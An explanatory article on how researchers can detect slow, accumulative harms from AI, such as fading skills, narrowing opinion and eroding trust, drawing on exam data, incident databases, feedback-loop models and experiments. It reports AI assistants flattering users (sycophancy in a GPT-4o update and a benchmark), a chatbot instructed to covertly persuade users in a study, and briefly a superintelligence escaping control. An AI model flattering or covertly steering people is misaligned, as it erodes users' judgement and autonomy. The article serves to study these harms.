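# How to detect slow societal harms from AI that no single event reveals

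## What are slow, diffuse harms, and why does no single event reveal them?

Some harms from technology are distinct events, such as a car crash or a leaked password. Others build up over months of ordinary use and are spread thinly over many people, so researchers can find them only by comparing measurements from different times or different groups. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the general public in late 2022, researchers have started looking for such harms from artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether skills fade when people stop practising them, whether opinions become more alike, and whether people trust each other less.

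A county in central China shows how teachers, pupils, parents and administrators can all miss such a harm. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) estimates that pupils there who took up AI tools lost about a fifth of their average exam score within six months. But a teacher usually sees a pupil in only one subject, and a fall of that size in one subject is not extraordinary. It occurred in roughly 4% of monthly observations of pupils who did not use AI. Pupils and parents saw the marks in every subject, but the decline took half a year and homework marks rose in the meantime, so nothing pointed to the AI tool. School administrators watched averages, and by June 2024, when few pupils had started using AI, the estimated loss across all the county's pupils was only 3.4%. It took another year to reach 9.9%. The percentages come from the exam data, but the idea that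 they explain why nobody reacted is a plausible conjecture.

Accumulative harm develops through repeated use or feedback, although each single use looks acceptable. The idea comes partly from a debate about much larger harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes by which AI might end humanity or permanently cripple it. On the decisive route, one abrupt, large-scale event does the damage, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor but which together change the climate.

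Only the structure of that argument applies to fading skills or narrowing opinion. Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis with systems analysis and an imagined scenario set in 2040. These make the path conceivable but don't show how likely it is. An accumulative harm also doesn't have to end in collapse. Pupils who know less are worse off even if nothing collapses. Kasirzadeh also depicts the accumulative path as a zigzag with partial recoveries, and the possibility of recovery is important for everyday harms.

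*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives an everyday hypothetical example, in which a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of what happened and breaks no content rule, so a reviewer who saw only that reply would pass it. Across many sessions, though, the assistant keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations this person accepts, and other readings become harder to consider.

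Li and colleagues call the resulting oversight "trajectory neglect", meaning that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they judge safety by vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They see a sample of acceptable replies and wrongly conclude that a system is safe for sustained use. Counting bad replies more carefully would not correct this mistake, because harms don't accumulate simply by adding up small failures. Repetition can make a claim sound more credible, and details that a user gave away separately can reveal more once someone combines them. A later reply can also undo the effect of an earlier one. This is a position paper's argument about what to investigate, and Li and colleagues state that their example is not evidence that assistants generally behave this way.

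They say such harm is hard to see because of problems with salience, attribution and measurement. The most obvious problem is salience, since anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves nothing comparable to show. Attribution is hard because people bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to the tool, so when a person changes, the tool is only one of several possible causes. Measurement is hard because a test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring rule, but researchers testing people must choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. Even then, an average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly.

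Slow change can go unnoticed even when it adds up to a large effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to track how long students worked on word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on these problems fell by 2.8% a quarter. Few instructors would notice that within a term, but over eleven quarters it compounded to a reported fall of 26.9%. The same records showed no detectable change among Grade 5 pupils.

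Li and colleagues are right that a harm with low visibility may still be significant, but low visibility does not establish that it is. Without a comparison, an observer cannot distinguish a harm too gradual to notice from no harm at all.

### Skill, trust and variety need different measurements

The right measurement depends on where the change takes place. Skill belongs to individuals, so to tell whether it is fading, researchers have to test the same people more than once, without the AI, and compare their results with those of similar people who did not use it. Work that people do with the AI cannot show whether they have kept the skill, as the rising homework marks in the Chinese county illustrate.

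Trust depends on both people in a relationship, so AI can damage it even for someone who never uses AI. Suppose a teacher begins to doubt every good essay because some pupils have had a chatbot write theirs. A pupil who wrote an honest essay loses the teacher's trust too, and testing that pupil's abilities would not reveal the loss. Researchers studying trust therefore have to question both sides of a relationship, including people who avoid AI.

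Variety of opinion exists only across a group of people. Three people might rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, then 4, 5 and 6 after a year of consulting the same assistant. The average is 5 both times, so a survey that tracks only the average would show no change. No one has moved more than two points or adopted an objectionable view, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings has shrunk from six points to two. Detecting this requires comparing the three people's ratings with each other, not just with their own earlier ratings.

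One habit could cause all of these harms at once. Students who let a chatbot draft their essays may get less practice at writing, make their teachers suspicious, and hand in much the same argument as their classmates. A researcher would need separate data for each effect, and one who found no sign of the first would still know little about the others.

### When a change counts as a harm

Li and colleagues point out that not every change in a user is evidence of harm. People ask for advice because they want to think or act differently afterwards, and studies of AI companions report that users feel less lonely for a while after using them. The drop in time students spent on word problems is ambiguous too, because a good explanation also shortens the work. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto therefore needed placement assessments as well, to look for effects on what students had learned.

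*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". Deciding what counts as harm therefore requires a judgement about people's interests, which data alone cannot supply. A driver who no longer remembers routes because a phone does it may think the convenience is worth it. Much the same loss of practice and recall could harm a pupil who has to sit a closed-book entrance exam.

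Researchers who want to claim harm should therefore name the adverse outcome before they have the data, and explain why it is bad and for whom. They should also fix in advance the period, the comparison group and the smallest change that would matter, and list the benefits that might outweigh the loss. Otherwise they could mistake chance for harm. If they check twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose the outcome or search through subgroups afterwards can nearly always find something that got worse. Stating the smallest meaningful change in advance also makes a null result more useful, because a sufficiently precise study can then rule out a harm of that size instead of merely failing to find one.

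### Why incident databases do not register these harms

Public databases of AI incidents are the most obvious place to look for evidence of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified six mechanisms of harm from incident reports and regards the reports as a way to spot emerging risks. However, the databases miss accumulative harm, and adding more entries would not fix this.

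Incident databases tend to miss slow harms partly because of how they define an incident. The AI Incident Database's definition requires a harm or near-harm "event", and AIAAIC's adds that the event is "sudden". Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI from these two sources and concluded that harms without a single precipitating event, such as the decline of critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, are unlikely to appear there. This omission also affects the picture of who is harmed, because most of the incidents they analysed hurt people who had not used the AI system themselves, whereas the missing harms may fall largely on its users.

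The databases also depend on news coverage, which favours the acute and dramatic. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give a sense of the gap. They looked for conversations with users in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held 12 fully matching entries for 2025, a few of them about large numbers of users at once. Their own estimate for that year was about 4 million conversations. That figure stretches OpenAI's published percentages over all other chatbots, so it is rough, but no plausible correction would bring it near the number of entries. For harms this private or diffuse, they recommend surveys and data from the platforms. (A count of incidents also lacks a denominator, the amount of use behind it.)

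To call something an AI incident, an editor also has to believe that the harm would not have happened without the AI. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases and found that for psychological harm from chatbots, nobody can determine this from a single interaction. The case qualified as serious only when they grouped many interactions together. They use the term "standing conditions" for ongoing, mild harms across large populations, with no onset, end or single incident to isolate. The reporting duties in the EU AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, assume discrete events. They fit standing conditions badly because such a condition would trigger them either constantly or never.

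Incident databases do contain some harms of this kind. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by editors of that database, reports that it indexes some harms "potentially unobservable at the individual level". One entry concerns reports that YouTube's recommendations showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. But someone must have compared what doubters and other viewers were shown before the entry could be written, because a database cannot make such comparisons itself. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, proposes linking repeated incidents over time to capture cumulative harm. This would help only where the harm consists of recognisable incidents.

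Company disclosures also tend to omit these harms. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risk reports that companies file for investors in the United States. The filings left out the relevant type of risk in 98% of cases involving damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power, compared with 33% of cases involving system failures. They think this is probably because harm to the public rarely gives any one person a claim against the company, and so rarely becomes a financial risk.

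### The comparison behind a claim of harm

If no single event shows the harm, the evidence has to come from a comparison. Ideally, researchers would compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people or society without the AI use. If a pupil uses AI, for example, researchers can see the pupil's exam score but not the score the same pupil would have got without AI. Every method for detecting slow harm estimates this kind of missing outcome. The pupil's score from last year is a poor estimate if, say, the exam has become harder.

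Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both AI use and the outcome. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents in the Chinese county who leave to work elsewhere, which might lead their children to use AI tools and also lower their marks. Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect is really the cause. If heavy users of an assistant are lonely, the assistant may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were lonely. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that both can be true.

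Random assignment deals with both problems by letting chance decide who uses the AI. A coin toss is unrelated to absent parents or loneliness, so the groups differ on average only in what the researcher assigned. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. Those with AI access scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Randomisation makes the comparison reliable only for the treatment and period tested, so this result from one supervised assignment does not refute the Chinese result, which concerned months of unsupervised homework.

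Finally, researchers need a common scale for results from different tests. They often state an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between two groups divided by the ordinary spread between people:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) / SD

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI group scores 2 points lower, the effect is −0.2 SD. The size of an effect in SD depends on which scores are used to calculate the SD. In the Chinese county, the 20% fall in pupils' average marks equals 1.4 SD, which World Bank manager Demombynes compares with a gain of 0.31 SD from a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The fall in mathematics alone was slightly larger, at 22%, but equals only 0.84 SD, because marks in a single subject vary more from pupil to pupil than averages over seven or nine subjects do. Strömberg and colleagues note that education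 research more commonly uses the single-subject SD, and by that measure their effects are about half as large.

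## When do small effects add up, and when do they fade?

People who use an AI system every week meet its influence again before the earlier influence has worn off, so the size of the effect a year later depends on how much of it survives from each week to the next. The simplest model of repeated exposure is:

next week's effect = (1 − decay + reinforcement) × this week's effect + weekly push

The effect is the difference from the counterfactual, in standard deviations. The weekly push is what one week of use adds by itself, such as a slight shift of opinion after a few conversations. Decay is the share of the existing effect that disappears in a week because people forget, hear other views or go back to practising a skill. Reinforcement is how much the existing effect adds to itself, as a share of its size. For example, someone who has become a little less confident at writing may hand more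 of it to an assistant and so lose confidence faster.

Suppose the push is 0.02 standard deviations (SD) a week, which is too small to notice in a single person. The table shows the effect in SD under different assumptions.

| | After 3 weeks | After 8 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% decay, no reinforcement | 0.054 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| No decay, no reinforcement | 0.060 | 0.16 | 1.04 |
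| Reinforcement 2 points above decay | 0.061 | 0.17 | 1.80 |

With 10% decay, the effect is 0.02 after the first week. In the second week, 0.018 of that remains and the push adds another 0.02, for a total of 0.038. The third week brings it to 0.054. It levels off at 0.20, where the 10% weekly loss equals the weekly push of 0.02. With no decay, 52 weekly pushes add up to 1.04. When reinforcement exceeds decay by 2 percentage points, the effect grows like a debt with compound interest. The formula sets no upper limit on this growth, but real skills and opinions have limits, so it can hold for only part of a longer period.

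The largest and smallest effects differ by 0.007 SD after three weeks, which only a very large trial could detect, but after a year one is nine times the other. A straight-line projection from the first three weeks would predict about 1 SD after a year in every case, and would be badly wrong in two of them.

### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether small effects accumulate. The best-known example comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated that differences in skill between major-league batters account for only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat (a correlation of 0.056). But a typical player bats about 550 times in a season, so luck mostly averages out while skill stays the same. If the luck is independent from one turn to the next, skill accounts for about 64% of the variation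 in season averages.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, apply this reasoning to psychology. They regard a correlation of 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 SD between two equal groups, as very small for a single event but potentially consequential before long. Suppose a student's agreeableness improves each of her social encounters by that much. If she has 20 encounters a day, within a month she has had as many as a baseball player has at-bats in a season, and the effect should show in her popularity.

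The baseball example fits the no-decay case because a hit made in April still counts in September. It also depends heavily on luck being independent from one turn at bat to the next. If just 1% of the variation in each turn at bat came from something unrelated to skill that lasted all season, such as a nagging injury, skill's share of the variation in season totals would fall from 64% to 21%. The injury's effect would then add up over the season along with the effect of skill.

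Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, object that defenders of small effects tend to pick one mechanism that would enlarge an effect and overlook those that would shrink it. One recent defence had 48 citations when they checked, and 31 of these used it to argue that some result was important. None of the citing articles considered why the result might not be. Primbs et al. (2022) likewise warned that such arguments could justify calling any small effect important.

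Several of the opposing mechanisms that Anvari and colleagues list correspond to terms in the weekly model. People get used to a repeated stimulus, which shrinks the push. They may resist an influence once they notice it, which can reverse the push. Their well-being tends to return to a set point after a disturbance, which is a form of decay. Reasoning alone often cannot determine which mechanism will be strongest. For example, a person whom others expect to behave badly may start to do so, and the effect could be larger in daily life, where many people may share that expectation, than in a laboratory study with one observer. But people also make an effort to disprove false expectations. Anvari and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state, in a form others can test, which mechanisms they expect to operate and why the opposing ones should be weaker.

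Funder and Ozer accept that many effects stop growing or reverse, but add that their consequences can still accumulate. In their example, an exhausting job makes a woman slightly more likely to lose her temper with her spouse each evening. She recovers overnight, so her tiredness never builds up, but two years of slightly more frequent quarrels may still damage the marriage. Similarly, a chatbot's influence on someone's opinion might fade within a month, while a vote cast or a job given up during that month would remain so. A study that measured only the opinion would not detect these lasting consequences.

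Both sides are right, in that some effects fade and some reinforce themselves. Estimating how strongly a particular effect does either requires evidence about that effect, and a single measurement isn't enough, however precise it is.

### Feedback loops that could supply reinforcement

Reinforcement requires a feedback loop, in which the effect so far changes what the person or the AI does next. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop between one user and a chatbot. People's beliefs shape how they word their questions. The chatbot fits its answers to that wording and to past conversations, and people tend to trust its answers. Their next questions are then slightly narrower, and their confidence can rise although they have learned nothing new. The paper calls the result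 drift, a gradual and often unnoticed move towards a state that the person would not have reached alone. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how strong the loop is.

Training data creates another feedback loop. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that AI-generated text increasingly enters the public collections that developers use to train later models, so errors and biases could compound from one generation of models to the next. The people who label training data also sometimes use an AI model to do it. Each cycle takes as long as training and releasing a new model, so a study lasting a few weeks would miss the effect.

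Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, which Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments help to cause the default. Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Here they depend on the model in use, so the model's expected error, known as its performative risk, is

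PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on its predictions, and ℓ for its error on one case z. Because θ affects both the predictions and the cases, the error can fall for two reasons. The model may predict the world better, or its predictions may make the world fit them. The bank's model would get credit for defaults that it had helped to cause, so a check of its accuracy would not reveal the harm.

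Acting on a prediction can make it less or more likely to come true. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In the weekly model, self-negating predictions like the first add to decay and self-fulfilling ones like the second add to reinforcement, so finding a feedback loop doesn't show that an effect will grow.

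*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a feedback loop by having AI agents make the same kind of choice with and without one. The study used 168,480 agents built on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents could not see earlier recommendations, two halves of the same population favoured nearly the same songs. When agents could see them, small early leads grew, and repeated runs produced different hits.

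In an older experiment of similar design, people's choices gradually moved back towards the songs that listeners had preferred independently. The AI populations were less able to correct themselves. But more capable models were less prone to runaway cascades, and GPT-5 diverged from independent judgement about as much as people did. The comparison with people is loose because they heard music and the agents only read lyrics.

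### How people pick up an AI system's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a feedback loop that includes people, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

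The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the faces don't predict the answers well, the more common answer is a good guess. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", after which it classified every array as "more sad". When they trained it on correct answers, also 53% "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

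A new group of 50 people judged faces alone, then completed 300 trials with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted toward "more sad", from 49.9% when they judged alone to 50.7% in the first of six blocks with the network and 61.4% in the last.

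No such rise occurred when other people's answers replaced the network's. Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source. The share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% among participants who thought the network was another person. It reached 54.6% among those who thought other people's answers came from an AI, although the same kind of answers had no detectable effect when labeled correctly.

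The researchers found a similar influence with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

However, when participants estimated the direction of moving dots, their own estimates became more accurate the longer they worked with an accurate algorithm. With repeated use, people seem to pick up an AI's consistent tendencies, whether good or bad. Participants also believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equal.

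These experiments provide good evidence of a push but weaker evidence of reinforcement. A constant push also produces a curve that rises and then levels off, and the rise to 61% might have stopped near the network's own 65%. The researchers never retrained the network on the second group's answers, so they did not test a second round of the loop. The experiments also leave open how long the bias lasts. The baseline trials show a small sign of decay, since people judging alone began with a slight bias towards "more sad" and soon lost it.

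### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such a loop running continuously through a whole population. "Lock-in" here means that some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. In the model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, and each person keeps receiving new measurements of it that are noisy but unbiased. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's combined belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means trusting it a tenth as much.

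The trouble starts because people treat the AI as an independent source, although its view already contains theirs. They count their own evidence twice, the AI learns from the result, and they count it again. Everyone's belief settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

The product measures how strongly a belief returns after passing from the people to the AI and back. If it is below 1, the belief's influence shrinks with each round trip, and new measurements eventually prevail. If it is greater than 1, that influence grows until it overwhelms new measurements, and the probability of settling on the truth is zero. An effect in the weekly model also grows without limit once reinforcement exceeds decay.

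With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in. The threshold would be far lower for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. If the AI gives each of its N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own judgement. The model also omits forces that pull people back towards the truth, such as fact-checking.

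Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was a summary of the group's own beliefs. On all four questions, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often real people would behave this way.

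Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They predicted that variety in users' messages would turn downwards when a newer version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an older one. On their main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, this happened at all three version changes they could test. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six versions of that analysis pointed to a fall in variety after updates, but the fall was statistically significant in only two.

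Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. People may ask a new version for different things without changing what they believe.

### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested more directly whether small influences add up in ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform, let registered voters from three US states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different conditions. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to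 change their mind about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. These effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The comparison calls for some caution because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it had time to fade.

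The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people the covert arguments did reach was only 0.068 SD. Users whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. A passing mention in a conversation about something else may be much weaker than a sustained argument.

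The result rules out a steady push of 0.02 SD a week in this setting. Under the assumptions in the table, such a push would have produced between 0.11 and 0.17 SD after eight weeks, well above the top of the confidence interval. The result doesn't show the effect of a smaller push over a longer period. If a constant push produced the 0.034 SD, a year of it would produce 0.06 SD with 10% decay and 0.22 SD with none. With reinforcement 2 points above decay, it would produce 0.36 SD, the same as the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth, but they are a weak test because few people had encountered the arguments in the early weeks.

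A side experiment on the same platform gives a rough idea of how quickly effects fade. Before the main treatment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it lost about 16% a week. At that rate, the total effect of a weekly push of 0.02 SD would level off at about 0.13 SD. Both measurements are uncertain enough that the true rate could be much lower or higher. Still, influence does not always fade quickly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

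The covert group also showed signs of resistance. Its participants rated the chatbot 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did and were 0.11 SD less inclined to continue using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people per conversation but lose more users.

The experiment mostly did not test the loops that could reinforce an effect. Its chatbot argued against people's views, whereas the loop that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe works mainly by confirming them. The covert instruction stayed fixed, so the study could not show what happens when developers train new models on conversations that earlier models have influenced. Velez and colleagues add that a company could train a model to persuade, which might have a larger effect than an instruction. However, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects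 on more polarised issues.

These findings may not apply to skills either. A student who has a chatbot write every essay misses some practice each time, whereas a chatbot can argue for a policy only when the subject comes up.

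## What can testing before release show, and what can it not?

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model or product before the public can use it, but it can take months of use to learn whether a small effect fades or grows. Most of this testing examines what the model produces. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions and score each answer, or hold a short conversation with it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) points out that many conversation tests use messages written in advance, so the user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful output. The newsletter Interconnects lists the checks OpenAI described in 2025: standard tests of ability, spot checks by experts, safety tests in high-risk areas, and A/B tests, which compare two versions by how long people use them and how they rate them.

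Testing before release can find faults that might lead to slow harm, which gives developers a chance to correct them. *FIGS* (2026) tests assistants for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In its simulated conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 67–72% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 38–42%, depending on which model played the user. But these figures cover only the assistants' replies. They don't show whether a year of such replies would change a person, or by how much.

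The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results and what happens in the real world. Many tests fail to measure the ability they are meant to, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Good scores also don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study it cites, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

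A better test could have caught the warm models' errors before release, because the errors were already in their answers. But an evaluator can't find a slow harm such as loss of skill before release, because it doesn't exist until people have used the product.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined how closely existing measures are tied to harm, using 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output, and 25% how users interact with the output (some fell into more than one group). Only 27% came with a criterion for interpreting the result. The researchers found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users experienced. All 205 measures they linked to society-wide harm concerned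 lost information or environmental damage, rather than cultural, economic or political harm.

The review covers computing research up to early 2024, so it misses newer work and most of psychology. The measures could still be useful even without a traced link. A measure of offensive language may well predict that people will feel insulted, but someone has to check whether it does.

### What is missing from a test

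Most obviously, tests before release leave out the passage of time. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. The user may simply be curious if all ten mentions come in one session, but mentions once a week for ten weeks may point to a more serious problem. The amount of text is similar, so a model that estimates elapsed time from the amount of text could respond the same way in both cases.

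The example is hypothetical, and ten mentions in an hour could also indicate an emergency. But it suggests a useful test. Evaluators could put dates on ten short conversations and check whether the model detects the pattern. This would test only how well the model accounts for time. It would leave out what happens to the user over ten real weeks, including how they sleep, how often they see friends, and whether they act on what the chatbot said in week two.

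Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals also shift over months, often for reasons unrelated to AI, while tests usually give the user one goal and a fixed character. A student might ask an assistant to explain a proof in October and to write the whole assignment in March. An evaluator who tested only the October questions would miss the harmful habit that developed later.

The product that people use also contains more than the model. Li and colleagues note that memory settings, the company's instructions and access to information can change what the same model does from one session to the next. They want companies to report which configuration they tested. For example, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model too agreeable, combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Willison (2025), a blogger, quotes OpenAI's early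 assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that memory made the problem worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Mass adoption is even harder to reproduce before release. If one worker writes reports twice as fast, she may go home early, but if everyone does, her employer may come to expect twice as many reports. Institutions also respond in ways that can reduce or increase the harm. A school that discovers AI-written homework might base more of the mark on supervised exams, which would give pupils a reason to practise again, or it might set longer essays, which would tempt them to delegate more. How much harm the same model does would therefore depend on a choice each school makes only after the release. Bengio and colleagues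 call it "highly speculative" that small losses of personal autonomy could add up to effects on society as a whole, and note that methods for measuring such effects are lacking.

### Does training reward what pleases people now?

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that the neglect of slow harm starts in training. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what they preferred. This assumes that what people like when they rate an answer reliably predicts what will benefit them later. Denton and colleagues call the resulting disregard for later consequences "alignment myopia". For example, a student who receives a finished essay may rate it highly at once, but the lack of practice shows only at the exam. They think that training on written principles, which some developers use to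 rely less on ratings, has much the same weakness, because it still mostly involves judging answers in isolation.

The GPT-4o update supports the first step of this argument. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. But it also reported that its main reward signal had limited sycophancy until the new changes weakened that signal, so training can also discourage flattery.

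There is also some evidence that agreeable answers have delayed harmful effects. Denton and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week randomised trial that compared a sycophantic assistant with neutral and challenging ones.

Most of the other evidence they cite concerns AI use in general. One example is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded as they used AI. A tool never trained on ratings could have had the same effect, since specialists lose practice whenever a machine does part of their work. They also cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues to support the claim that AI use contributes to social withdrawal and loneliness. According to Li and colleagues, the updated report of that trial found that participants' assigned conditions had no significant effect. Heavier users did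 fare worse, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot.

Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause of the harms they list. Their evidence makes it plausible that immediate ratings encourage sycophancy and that sycophancy harms some users over time. But it doesn't show that a different training method would prevent the loss of skills or the narrowing of ideas. To find out, researchers could train one version of a model on immediate ratings and another on ratings that people give a month later, randomly assign users to one version or the other, and compare what happens to them.

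Waiting longer for feedback might not be enough either. Denton and colleagues recall that developers of recommendation systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, moved from counting clicks to estimating "long-term value". In practice, they mostly measured this value by whether people kept coming back, which people also do when they cannot stop using a product.

### Simulated users

Evaluators can extend a test over many sessions by having a second language model play the user. This is cheap and exposes no real person to a harmful chatbot. For example, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated people with various mental-health vulnerabilities and scores the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 on several risks, including how far they encourage or allow unhealthy dependence. Li and colleagues suggest also testing for other behavior, such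 as becoming more certain about an unresolved interpretation or bringing up a vulnerability in an unrelated conversation. Evaluators can run the same scenario with memory on and off, or change the order in which the user reveals things.

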